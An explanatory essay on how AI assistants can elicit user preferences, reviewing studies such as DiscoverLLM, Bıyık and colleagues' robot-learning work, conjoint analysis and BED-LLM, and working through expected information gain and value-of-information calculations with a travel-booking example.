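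The models did show examples, but their descriptions often repeated the features the shopper had already asked for and left out the ones that might have given the shopper a new idea. In 35% of conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the shopper asked for more detail about an item and learned nothing new. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, recommended items that didn't exist in 47% of its conversations.

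Saracay and colleagues then replaced the models' descriptions with automatically generated ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1-mini, the share of preferences that shoppers had formed rose from 44% to 61%, and the success rate rose from 36% to 46%. With gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the success rate rose from about 19% to 30%. Both models did worse in all three catalogues when they were given the shoppers' purchase histories.

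Fuller descriptions help partly because the shopper is simulated and can process 77 features of a shirt, whereas a person would probably stop reading after six. A sensible assistant would therefore pick out two or three features that differ between the options and that the user hasn't mentioned. For the academic's hotels, these might be the desk, the street noise and when breakfast ends.

The simulated shoppers may also be a poor match for real ones. The benchmark sorts features by comparing each customer's purchases with the whole catalogue. If someone buys cotton much more often than chance would predict, cotton counts as something they can readily ask for. But this method makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers, which implies that they need an explanation before they can prefer one novelist to another. Price is a search feature for only 14 of the 100 clothes shoppers.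 The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often real users would be stuck, and newer models may do better. The lack of explanations doesn't depend on the sorting, because it concerns what the assistants wrote.

### Drafts that reveal the next requirement

Someone who wants a poem or an essay can have almost anything, while a shopper is limited to what is in the catalogue. Each draft may also raise questions that would have made no sense before it existed. Kim and colleagues describe an essay writer who could not say what tone they wanted, and they built DiscoverLLM to train assistants for this kind of work.

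They begin with a finished piece, such as a story, and have a language model list its specific requirements. The model then makes these more and more general and arranges them in trees, with the most general at the top. In one tree, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and "is set indoors". A typical piece has about 27 requirements in five or six trees. The simulated user at first knows only a few at the top and can't discover a requirement until they have discovered the one above it.

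Suppose the user asks for a poem about an animal and the assistant writes one about a dog in a kitchen. The draft has a pet and an indoor setting, and the user now realises that they want both. A question that named either requirement would also have revealed it. The dog counts as a near miss for a cat.

Each undiscovered requirement has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each near miss adds 0.25 towards it. Say the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A reply that offers a dog and a hamster scores 0.5, which falls short but lowers the threshold to 0.1. One more near miss on the next turn then makes the requirement "emerge". The user can now hint at it, perhaps by asking for a more independent animal, but has to cross the threshold again before they can ask for a cat. The model thus allows for people who work out what they want by seeing options that aren't quite right.

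The assistant's reward for each reply is the number of newly discovered requirements minus a penalty for length:

R = (|I_{t+1}| − |I_t|) − min(λ · max(0, n − τ), 1)

I_t is, as before, the user's set of requirements at turn t, and n is the length of the reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most of the training, λ was 0.001 and τ was 250. A reply of 750 tokens that reveals two requirements therefore scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The penalty can't exceed 1, so it stops growing once a reply reaches 1,250 tokens.

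Kim and colleagues used these rewards to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba. They measured the share of requirements each uncovered in five turns, excluding those found by every model or by none. In creative writing, the best of the trained Qwen versions uncovered 45.2%. The untrained model uncovered 35.2%, or 39.0% when instructed to help users explore. In technical writing, training did not improve Llama's results.

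Instructions alone had opposite effects on the two models. Llama asked more clarifying questions, which the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score in the drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options instead and improved on most tasks. Telling an assistant to "explore what the user wants" may therefore just lead it to ask more questions.

The test with people was less conclusive. Seventy-five people each wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained version and 72% for the one with added instructions. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained and untrained versions differed by only one person.

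People who used the trained version were satisfied sooner, though, and took no longer to finish. Some said it anticipated what they were thinking. Others found the options overwhelming or rather standardised, and one complained that it removed a whole idea when they had only asked for an adjustment. The version with added instructions had done better than the untrained one with simulated users, but people rated it lowest, and some felt it wasted time before starting. The groups were small, so this may be chance, or people may mind extra turns more than simulated users do.

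Kim and colleagues assume that users already lean towards whatever they discover, so the assistant can't steer the simulated user towards something they don't want. A real user who sees three story ideas and picks the one with a cyberpunk city may have discovered a taste for it, or may just have picked the best of the three. DiscoverLLM's reward doesn't distinguish between these cases, so training on it could teach a model to create preferences as readily as it uncovers them.

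The model also assumes that people keep a preference once they have found it. Kim and colleagues checked this in the 75 conversations and found a real reversal in only four. In one, a person asked for fantasy and later for something "grounded in reality". But a person checked only the conversations that a language model had selected, so there may have been more reversals. The task also took only about 15 minutes, which gave people little time to change their minds.

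### Several options or one draft

*Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) tested whether designers do better to improve one idea or try several. In the study, 33 people designed web advertisements for a student magazine. Everyone made five trial versions and a final one, with the same amount of time and feedback. Half received comments after each version, while the others made three versions before getting any comments, then made two more.

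The second group's final advertisements got 445 clicks per million showings, compared with 398 for the first group's, and experts rated them slightly higher, at 24.4 against 21.7 out of 50. People in the first group, who got comments after every version, tended to keep fixing their first idea. Nearly half of them took the comments as negative, while nobody in the second group did. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* also reports better results and wider exploration when people develop several designs at once, although the participants seemed largely unaware of the benefit.

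These people were making designs, while the academic is only reacting to drafts, so the results apply only loosely to an assistant's drafts. Variety may not have been the main cause, because people whose versions differed more did not get more clicks. Dow and colleagues suggest that comparing comments on several versions side by side helped. They also cite a 2006 study by Tohidi and colleagues that is closer to the academic's situation. In it, people who saw one design held back harsh criticism for fear of offending the designer, and people who saw several were more critical. Users may worry less about offending a machine, but picking one of several drafts is still easier than explaining what is wrong with a single draft.

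The DiscoverLLM results suggest that an assistant needs to stop offering alternatives now and then and commit to a draft. The untrained version of Qwen almost never offered alternatives. In creative writing, 91% of its three-turn sequences consisted entirely of single drafts. After an early stage of training, the model offered options or asked questions three times running in 43% of sequences, but it uncovered no more of the user's requirements than the untrained model (34.9% against 35.2%). The most successful version switched between single drafts and options or questions. Drafts are needed because some requirements only come up once others are in place. For example, a user can't decide how the cat in a poem should die until the poem includes a cat.

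The user's last comment can help the assistant decide whether to offer several versions or make one change. If the academic reads a draft email to the conference organisers and says "something's off", another revision would be a guess, so the assistant could offer a warmer version, a shorter one and one that gets to the request sooner. If the academic says "cut the second paragraph", the assistant should do just that. Three new versions would be annoying, and the academic would have to check that each still had the parts they liked.

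The options also have to differ in useful ways. DiscoverLLM's options were sometimes too alike to help, a common weakness of language models. In technical writing, the model did the opposite and varied conventions that every news article has to follow. The academic would not be helped by three business hotels from the same chain, or by a choice between a hotel, a campsite and a houseboat.

The assistant should vary the options according to what it is trying to learn. If it is unclear which features matter, the hotels should differ in many ways, so that the academic has a chance to notice the missing desk. To find out how much the academic values a desk, the assistant should show two hotels that differ only in the desk and the price.

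A draft doesn't have to be complete. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), which compares how people hand over long pieces of work to humans and to AI, suggests matching the draft to what is unclear. An outline lets the user remove a topic before the AI works on it, while one finished paragraph shows the depth and tone. The AI could also leave comments in the draft where it is unsure, with alternatives. So the academic could get an outline of the week, with travel on Tuesday and the talk on Wednesday, but a fully written opening for the email.

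People also feel free to change rough drafts. In the preliminary study by Kim, Xia and colleagues, one participant said that shadows and rounded edges made an app look finished, so it didn't occur to him that he could alter it. Another said that once he had seen the polished version, he couldn't think of anything better. So a finished draft can anchor the preference it was supposed to reveal. In the main study, people responded to 47% of the rough sketches they saw, more than for almost any other technique. But one participant regretted using a sketch for a task that was mostly about information, where the layout hardly mattered.

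### People differ in how they want to be asked

Participants in that study also had different preferences about questions. One liked having the marks there but rarely used them. Another wanted the system to be more proactive and ask more questions, but better ones. Several found the more insistent kinds intrusive. Participants responded to 50% of the marks that interrupted them and 37% of the quieter ones, but found both about equally welcome.

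Each of the 12 participants did a learning task, a writing task and a planning task. Kim, Xia and colleagues calculated that differences between participants accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome people found the questions, and differences between tasks for 4%. For how often people responded, the figures were 48% and 3%.

Much of this large difference comes from the number of groups. The researchers grouped the 36 sessions either by person (12 groups) or by task (three groups), and more groups tend to account for more of the variation. Even if neither the person nor the task mattered, grouping by person would account for about 31% of the variation on average (11/35), and grouping by task for about 6% (2/35). None of the results was statistically significant.

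Comparing each person's sessions gives better evidence. People who welcomed questions in the first two sessions also tended to welcome them in the third (a correlation of 0.69). Their choices about the apps themselves were not consistent in this way. For example, someone who picked a weekly calendar for one app picked a list of badges for the next. An assistant may therefore learn how the academic likes to be asked before it learns what they like, though 12 people are too few to rely on for this.

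Three participants then used the system for several days while it built a profile of how each liked to be asked. In the two cases reported, a person's own history predicted how they would feel about a mark better than other people's histories did, but it was hardly better at predicting whether they would respond. All three wanted one profile for everything, with sliders they could adjust for a particular task. One wanted more questions for research and anything involving personal data, and fewer when he was happy to let the system decide.

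Clicks alone are a poor basis for such a profile, because people rated the marks they ignored almost as welcome as the ones they used (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5). Some had looked at the alternative and preferred what they had. If the academic sees three hotels and keeps the one the assistant had already picked, the other two may still have been worth showing.

People responded to 24% of the marks the first time they appeared, but to only 13% to 15% of those that reappeared after being passed over. They were happier to see new marks after they had changed something themselves. So if the academic ignores a question about breakfast, the assistant should probably drop it, and ask again only if the academic switches to a hotel where breakfast costs $40.

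## Choosing the next question by expected information gain

Before booking anything, an assistant could ask the academic about layovers, airlines, early starts, hotel desks and more. The academic will put up with only a few questions, so the assistant has to choose which to ask. A standard approach in statistics and machine learning is to estimate how much the answer to each possible question is likely to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, then ask the question with the largest expected reduction.

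To choose a question this way, the assistant needs a list of things the user might want, with a probability for each. It also needs an *answer model*, which is the assumed probability of each answer to a question, given what the user wants. Most problems with the method are likely to come from the answer model.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If w stands for what the user wants and P(w) is its probability, the entropy is

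H(w) = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w)

Entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. If one possibility has a probability of 95% and the other 5%, the entropy is 0.29 bits, and it falls to 0 when the assistant is certain.

The *expected information gain* of a question is the average fall in entropy that the answer a will bring:

gain = H(w) − E[H(w | a)]

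E means an average, here over the answers the assistant might get. This definition doesn't make it obvious what a good question looks like, but a short derivation puts it in a more useful form:

1. Entropy is the average of −log₂ P, so the gain is the average of log₂ [P(w | a) / P(w)].
2. By Bayes' rule, P(w | a) / P(w) = P(a | w) / P(a).
3. The gain is therefore the average of log₂ P(a | w) − log₂ P(a), which equals

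gain = H(a) − E[H(a | w)]

H(a) is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer. E[H(a | w)] is the average uncertainty that would remain if the assistant already knew what the user wanted. This second term is large when people who want the same thing answer differently, or when one person would answer differently on different days. So the assistant should ask questions whose answers it can't predict but the user is sure of.

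In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) use this second form partly because it is easier to calculate. A person's preferences may have dozens of dimensions, while the answer to a question often has only two possible values. The paper describes the method as a search for the question on which the possible users disagree most while each is confident in their own answer.

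### Four questions about the same trip

Suppose the academic is equally likely to be a price user, who would pay $20 to save an hour, or a time user, who would pay $40. The assistant therefore starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. It plans to offer a choice between two flights.

A common answer model for such choices assumes that people usually pick the option they value more, but slip more often when the options are close:

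P(picks the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γd))

Here d is how much better the option is by the user's own values, in dollars, and γ measures how reliably people choose according to those values. Suppose γ is 0.085 per dollar. An offer to save one hour for $30 leaves the price user $10 worse off and the time user $10 better off, so each gives the answer that fits their values about 70% of the time. An offer to save three and a half hours for $105 has the same price per hour, but the wrong choice costs either user $35, so each gives the answer that fits their values 95% of the time.

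| Choice | Answers in character | H(a) | E[H(a \| w)] | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flights with the same price and duration | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Save 1 hour for $30 | 70% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Save 3.5 hours for $105 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| The same, but 60% of both types say "don't know" | 38% | 1.37 | 1.09 | 0.29 |

(The last row is slightly off because of rounding.)

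In the first three rows, the assistant has no idea which flight the academic will pick, so H(a) is always 1 bit. The gain differs only because users answer more reliably when more is at stake. If the assistant can already predict the answer, the gain is 0 bits. This happens if it asks whether the academic would like the same flight for less money, because both types will say yes.

The last row allows for an unformed preference. When 60% of both types have no answer, the gain falls to 40% of 0.71, because both types say "don't know" equally often and that reply is uninformative. Time users may be more likely to have an answer, since someone who has often paid to save time may well have thought about what it is worth. If 80% of time users could answer but only 40% of price users could, "don't know" would suggest a price user, and the gain would be larger than if both types said "don't know"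 at the same overall rate.

An answer model without a "don't know" option would overrate this question, scoring it at 0.71. It would also have to treat the academic's silence or shrug as an answer.

### The robot's mistake

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, brought this argument into robot learning. They imagine a household robot that picks up plates and must learn how fast its user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. A robot that aims to cut the range in half might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A perfectly accurate answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but nobody can tell the two apart. Offering 2 and 8 would divide the range at the same point, and most people could answer.

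The academic would face the same problem if the assistant offered to save six minutes for $3. Under the answer model above, each type would give the answer expected of that type 52% of the time, so the expected information gain would be about a thousandth of a bit.

At the time, many robot researchers chose questions by *volume removal*, which aims to rule out as many possible preferences as it can with each answer. If P(a) is the overall probability that the user gives answer a, the score of a question is

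1 − Σ P(a)²

With K options, the score is highest when all the answers are equally likely, and the maximum is 1 − 1/K. Bıyık and colleagues pointed out that K identical options always reach this maximum, because people pick each one equally often, even though their answer tells the robot nothing. The first three choices in the table all score 0.5, the maximum for two options. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck on another question before finding a useless one.

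Information gain avoids this because a question with identical options scores 0 bits, the lowest possible score. In simulations of four robot tasks, with 100 simulated users per task, it also learned preferences faster than volume removal. The simulated users gave far fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with questions picked at random. Random questions are fairly easy to answer because their two options are often quite different.

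Bıyık and colleagues also tested the questions on people. Fifteen participants watched simulations of a car and of a machine that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. With the car and the tossing machine, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and at the end they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain.

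These are good results for such small groups, but the participants had help that a traveller usually doesn't get. Before the questions began, they ranked plain-language descriptions of the task's features so that their answers would be more consistent. Carlson and Bond's participants also chose more consistently after thinking about features first. The study therefore shows that information gain picks better questions for people who have done some preparation, but not how well it works for people seeing the features for the first time.

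### "About equal" is different from "don't know"

The simulated users did better still when they could answer "about equal". To include this answer, Bıyık and colleagues assume that there is a smallest difference people can notice, δ. For two options worth R₁ and R₂, the probability of picking the first is

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁))

and the probability of "about equal" is

(exp(2δ) − 1) · P(1) · P(2)

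With δ = 1, people say "about equal" 46% of the time when the options are worth the same and 10% of the time when one is worth 3 units more. This answer therefore suggests that the two options have similar value to the user. In three of the four tasks, discarding these answers slowed learning.

But this models indifference, and an academic who has never thought about the value of an hour isn't indifferent. If "about equal" is the only way to avoid choosing, they will probably press it, and the assistant will conclude that three and a half hours are worth about $105 to them. An assistant should offer "about equal" and "don't know" as separate answers. It can learn a price from "about equal", but after "don't know" it should probably show an example or explain something before asking again.

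### When to stop asking

Each question takes time and attention, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty c from each question's expected information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest result, and stops asking when even that result is negative.

They prove that this rule is optimal under their assumptions, even though it looks only one question ahead. Once the robot has some answers, a further question is expected to reveal no more than it would have at the start, because earlier answers have already revealed some of the same information. If no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions can be worth asking either.

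Suppose each question tries the academic's patience enough that it should be asked only if its expected information gain is above 0.2 bits. The choice with an expected gain of 0.71 bits is therefore worth asking. If the academic answers it, the assistant is 95% sure of the academic's type, and another choice of the same kind would have an expected gain of only 0.17 bits, so the assistant should book.

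Setting the penalty for asking a question is difficult because nobody knows how many bits of information would justify a minute of irritation. Bıyık and colleagues set theirs using trial runs on simulated users. The rule then stopped close to the best moment for other simulated users, but this is weak evidence of when a person would have wanted it to stop.

A companion paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), adds that the robot should learn what it can without asking before it asks anything. People first show the robot roughly what to do, and the robot then asks about the details. A choice between two options gives at most 1 bit of information, so it makes sense to save questions for what the demonstrations leave open. For the academic, past bookings could serve as the demonstrations. But the paper also cites research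 in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do, so past behaviour may be a poor guide to what someone wants done on their behalf.

### Evenly matched options in market research

Market researchers faced a similar problem with *conjoint analysis*, in which people compare products and a program works out how much they value each feature. One of the most popular versions, adaptive conjoint analysis, shows each person pairs of products whose estimated values are as close as possible and asks how strongly they prefer one. Choosing pairs this way is called *utility balance*. The idea is that people reveal more about their values in a close comparison than in an easy one.

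Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found three problems with utility-balanced questions. They biased the estimates, making minor features look too valuable compared with major ones. In simulations, they were 26.5% less statistically efficient than a fixed set of questions, so the same number of answers gave less precise estimates. In a survey about laptop bags, response errors were 16% larger among the 80 people who got balanced questions than among the 88 who got fixed ones.

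The bias arises because the program uses earlier answers, which contain errors, to choose each new question. Some pairs look evenly matched only because an earlier answer was inaccurate. The program always chooses the pair that looks most even, so it tends to pick these pairs, and the next answer then leads it to overcorrect. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

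They describe the effects as modest, about as large as ordinary response error, but the effects could matter in a close decision. In the laptop-bag survey, the average estimated value of a handle was $27.91 with the balanced questions and $15.54 with the fixed ones. A firm that planned to charge $20 for a handle would have reached opposite conclusions from the two estimates. Different people answered the two sets of questions, though, so the bias may account for only part of the gap.

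Utility balance can still help when people choose between two products without rating how strongly they prefer one. Hauser and Toubia show that the best choice questions become more balanced as people's answers become more accurate. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) similarly report that an earlier method of adapting choice questions to each person improved estimates when response error was low but not when it was high.

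The information-gain formula explains this pattern. Two options can look evenly matched because the assistant doesn't know which one the user prefers, or because the user hardly prefers either. Either cause raises H(a), but only the second raises E[H(a | w)]. If people answer almost perfectly, E[H(a | w)] is close to zero, so the assistant can ignore it and choose evenly matched options. If people make many mistakes, ignoring it leads to questions like the one about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Houlsby and colleagues describe the same fault in methods based only on how unpredictable an answer is, which can keep selecting the cases with the noisiest answers.

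The formula leaves out one argument for hard questions. Some market researchers believe that people find close comparisons more interesting and think harder about them. Hauser and Toubia found no sign of this in the laptop-bag data. But in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment, people who began with hard choices seemed to settle their preferences sooner, while those who began with easy ones mainly gained confidence.

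### Information that cannot change the booking

A question can be very informative about the user and still be a waste of time. Suppose the only options are the ten-hour trip with a layover for $400 and the six-hour direct flight for $650. The direct flight saves four hours for $250, or $62.50 an hour, which is more than either type of user would pay. The question about saving three and a half hours for $105 would still yield 0.71 bits, but the assistant should book the layover whatever the academic answers.

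The *expected value of information* measures how much a question is likely to improve the final decision. To calculate it, the assistant finds the best option after each possible answer, averages the expected values of these options, and subtracts the expected value of the best option without asking, which gives $0 in this case.

If the direct flight costs $520, the answer can change the booking, because the price user would lose $40 by taking it and the time user would gain $40.

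| Question | Gain in bits | Value if direct costs $520 | Value if direct costs $650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 1 hour for $30 | 0.12 | $8.00 | $0 |
| Save 3.5 hours for $105 | 0.71 | $18.00 | $0 |
| The same, but 60% say "don't know" | 0.29 | $7.20 | $0 |

Even when the answer matters, the two measures can rank questions differently. The last question provides more than twice as many bits as the first but is worth slightly less. Its answer occasionally makes the assistant almost certain, which provides many bits, but usually the assistant still has to guess which booking to make.

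The difference can be much larger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the academic has to attend a lunch on the day of arrival. Only the $650 direct flight would get them there in time, and missing the lunch would be as bad as losing $2,000. If the assistant books the layover without asking, the expected loss is $100. Asking "Do you need to be there for lunch?" gives only 0.29 bits of information on average, because the answer is very probably no, but it is worth more than $90.

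Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, make the same criticism of information gain in robotics. Many different sets of preferences lead to the same behaviour, so a robot can waste questions telling them apart. Their method picks the question after which two possible users who both fit the answers are likely to agree on what matters for the task, such as how to rank the robot's possible movements. It did up to 85% better than information gain at learning preferences that carried over to a new setting. Information gain is a special case of their method, in which every detail of the user's preferences matters equally.

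There are still good reasons to choose questions by expected information gain. The expected value of information takes a lot of computation, because the assistant has to find the best option after every possible answer to every possible question. It also requires a list of options and some idea of how bad a mistake would be, and an assistant may have neither at the start. The academic will also travel again, and how much they value an hour may well change the next booking even though it can't change this one at $650. So an assistant with one booking to make should ask what could change it, while an assistant building a long-term profile has more use for general information. Even then, it should probably wait to ask until a real choice depends on the answer, when the academic has a reason to think about it.

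### When the best shortlist is also the best question

When an assistant shows a shortlist, it both makes a recommendation and asks a question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under fairly general conditions, the best set of a given size to recommend is also the best set of that size to ask about, as measured by the expected value of information. This holds even though the two purposes seem to conflict, since the safest recommendations may all be alike and the most revealing question may include options that nobody would want.

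Their longer paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), illustrates the result with four laptops. A shopper is equally likely to be a video editor who cares only about speed or a business traveller who cares only about battery life.

| Laptop | Value to the editor | Value to the traveller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
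| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |

A shop that can recommend only one laptop should pick 2 or 3. If it can recommend two, the best pair is 1 and 4, which includes neither of those. Each shopper then finds a laptop worth 1, whereas recommending 2 and 3 would leave each with a laptop worth 0.6.

The proof depends on a simple way of improving any set. The shop replaces each option with what it would recommend to a shopper who picked that option. Someone who picks laptop 2 over laptop 3 must be an editor, so laptop 1 replaces laptop 2. Likewise, laptop 4 replaces laptop 3.

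The new set contains whatever the shop would have recommended after each possible answer, so choosing from it is at least as good for the shopper as answering a question about the old set and then getting a recommendation. Any set is also at least as valuable when used as a question as when used as a recommendation, because the shop can always give the shopper the item they choose. Together, these facts mean that no question can beat asking the shopper to choose from the best recommendation set.

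The result depends on how people make mistakes:

| How people choose | Is the best set to recommend also the best to ask about? |
|---|---|
| They always pick the option they value most | Yes |
| They pick each of the other options with the same small probability | Yes, if the set is allowed to be smaller than the maximum size |
| They make more mistakes when options are close | Nearly. For two options, the most it can fall short is about 0.28/γ |

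The last row is the answer model from the trip example. With γ at 0.085 per dollar, asking about the best pair of flights to recommend would be at most about $3.30 worse than asking the best possible question. When people's choices are very noisy, the best options to recommend can differ from the best options to ask about. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, the two pairs had no options in common. But questions were barely worth asking in that example, since even the best one raised the expected value of the final recommendation only from 0.55 to 0.57.

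The theorem also looks only one question ahead and doesn't account for the answer's possible value on later trips. Within these limits, the assistant should show the academic a set of flights that would each be best for some plausible kind of traveller, rather than several similar flights that all do fairly well on average. If people choose without errors, the assistant also never has to include an imaginary flight, because some set of real ones is always at least as good a question. This is an advantage over swing weighting, which may require people to picture a flight that no airline sells.

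### If the question creates the preference

All these calculations assume that w exists before the question and stays the same afterwards. Viappiani and Boutilier call this a methodological convenience and accept that people often construct preferences while deciding. They argue that a system still has to find out those preferences. Their argument is reasonable if the preference lasts and the question didn't determine it.

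Suppose the academic has no view on the value of an hour, and that 95% of such people pick whichever flight the assistant describes first. The assistant doesn't account for this and uses the answer model in which 95% of people answer in character. It describes the cheap flight first, the academic picks it, and the assistant assigns a 95% probability to the academic being a price user. It calculates a gain of 0.71 bits, but the real gain is zero. If it had described the fast flight first, it would have assigned the same probability to the opposite conclusion.

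An answer model that included the effect of order would fix this particular error. The assistant would expect the academic to pick the first flight whatever they wanted, and the question would score 0. But someone has to know about the effect to include it. Standard answer models treat mistakes as random slips that depend only on how close the options are, but some inconsistencies in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets went overwhelmingly in one direction.

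A constructed preference that lasts is even harder to detect. After picking the cheap flight, the academic may start to think of themselves as someone who saves the department money, and then choose a cheap hotel too. The assistant's prediction would be correct, and its records would look the same as if the academic had always been thrifty. A company that tuned its answer model on such records would find that answers to the flight question predict later bookings very well. It would then rate the question as one that people can answer with confidence, even though the high accuracy might only reflect how strongly the question influences their choices.

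One way to check is to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. A company whose assistant has many users could have it describe the cheap flight first to a random half of them. If the order changes their answers, the company should lower its estimate of how much the question reveals. If the order also changes their later bookings, the question is shaping what they want. With a single user, the assistant could ask again later with the order reversed, although the user may remember their earlier answer and repeat it.

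Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens when preferences change during questioning. They simulated people who repeatedly choose between two cases, each described by a set of features, as someone might when deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. After some comparisons, the simulated person switched to a simpler, more complex or entirely different rule. The researchers compared random questions with two methods that choose questions based on earlier answers, including the one by Houlsby and colleagues.

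When there were only a few features, Houlsby and colleagues' method recovered from all three kinds of change and soon did better than random questions. When there were many features and the change was drastic, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit preferences the person no longer had. Both methods also lost their advantage when the person decided very differently from how the model assumed. Random mistakes in the answers harmed the results less than preferences that varied from one question to the next.

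So the method can tolerate some instability. But Keswani and colleagues changed the preferences on a schedule, regardless of the questions, so their simulations can't show what happens when the questions cause the change. The people were also simulated, so nobody had to work out what they thought about a moral dilemma.

The stopping rule can also fail when preferences are unformed. Its proof relies on the assumption that a question never becomes more informative later, but it can if the assistant helps the user form a preference in the meantime. Suppose a tradeoff question takes 0.3 bits' worth of the academic's patience and would bring only 0.29 bits, because 60% of people would say "don't know". Showing the academic some typical flights takes 0.1 bits' worth of patience and reveals nothing about what they want. Neither step is worth taking on its own, so an assistant following the rule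 would stop. But if seeing the flights cut the share of "don't knows" to 10%, the same question would bring 0.64 bits, which is 0.24 more than the patience both steps take. This assumes that the flights help the academic think about the choice without determining what they choose.

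## Estimating information gain with language models

The flight calculations needed a short list of users the academic might be, and an answer model for each. For a request like "find me somewhere nice to stay and plan my free afternoon", nobody has a complete list of what the person might want, or a formula for how likely a lover of old churches is to say yes to a boat trip. Several research groups have therefore used a language model to supply both. The model lists some things the user might want and, for each one, estimates how someone who wanted it would answer a question.

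### One method step by step

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, developed their method mainly on 20 Questions, where a model has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or object. Each turn goes like this:

1. The model lists about 15 hypotheses that fit the answers so far. The prompt asks for variety, and the program treats all of them as equally likely.
2. The model checks each hypothesis against the earlier questions. If an answer it received had less than a 20% chance under that hypothesis, the program discards the hypothesis. Those that survive stay on the list for the next turn.
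3. The model proposes 15 candidate questions.
4. For every pair of question and hypothesis, the model estimates the probability of each answer.
5. The program works out each question's expected information gain, using the same formula as for the flights.
6. The model asks the best question, and the program adds the answer to the record.

Suppose the celebrity is known to be a man born in the 20th century, and the model's list of candidates includes Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Banksy. In an illustration from the paper, the answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Given the person's identity, 0.17 bits would remain, so the information gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has almost as much uncertainty, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain even given that the person is Obama, so the gain is only 0.01 bits.

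Step 2 is necessary because language models often propose hypotheses that conflict with what they have already been told. After being told that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

Choudhury and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the results for GPT-4o on 100 celebrities:

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Celebrities identified |
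|---|---|
| Simply asked | 45% |
| Reasoned about what to ask, then asked | 63% |
| BED-LLM without discarding conflicting hypotheses | 52% |
| BED-LLM, but GPT-4o picked the question by its own judgment | 50% |
| BED-LLM, ignoring the uncertainty that would remain | 64% |
| BED-LLM | 86% |

Across all the models and topics, BED-LLM beat simply asking by an average of 37.4 percentage points. But with Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to play 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes for simply asking.

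Preferences are a harder test, because a question about taste rarely has one correct answer. Choudhury and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn the film ratings of 200 real people into short descriptions of their taste, then used a language model to simulate each person. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher average ratings than those of a model that simply asked questions, regardless of which models were used. However, simply asking did better against BED-LLM here than in 20 Questions. The paper reports the ratings only in graphs.

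When the program ignored the uncertainty that would remain, it did no better than simply asking, because it could waste turns on questions like the one about metal.

In the film test, the program's target was only five descriptions of taste at a time. If the real user resembles none of them, the score still measures only how well a question distinguishes between those five.

### Dividing up the possible solutions

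An assistant can also list possible results instead of possible users. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have a model produce several solutions that fit the request, propose five questions, and work out the answer to each question under each solution. They assume that each solution determines the answer to every question, so a question's score is the entropy of its answers, where an answer's probability is the share of solutions that give it.

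If the assistant drafts 20 plans for the academic's free afternoon, "indoors or outdoors?" might split them ten and ten and so score 1 bit. "Which of these 20 plans do you want?" would score 4.3 bits, but the academic would have to read all 20. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore prefer questions with a few possible answers that divide the solutions evenly.

The assumption works well for code, because a program gives a definite output for each input. The model writes several candidate programs, runs them on a test input, and asks which output is right if they differ. With up to four questions chosen this way, more of the final programs passed hidden tests than when the model asked questions without comparing outputs. The advantage was smaller for more capable models, so it may be smaller still for newer ones. In BED-LLM's celebrity games, though, GPT-4o gained about as much as the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

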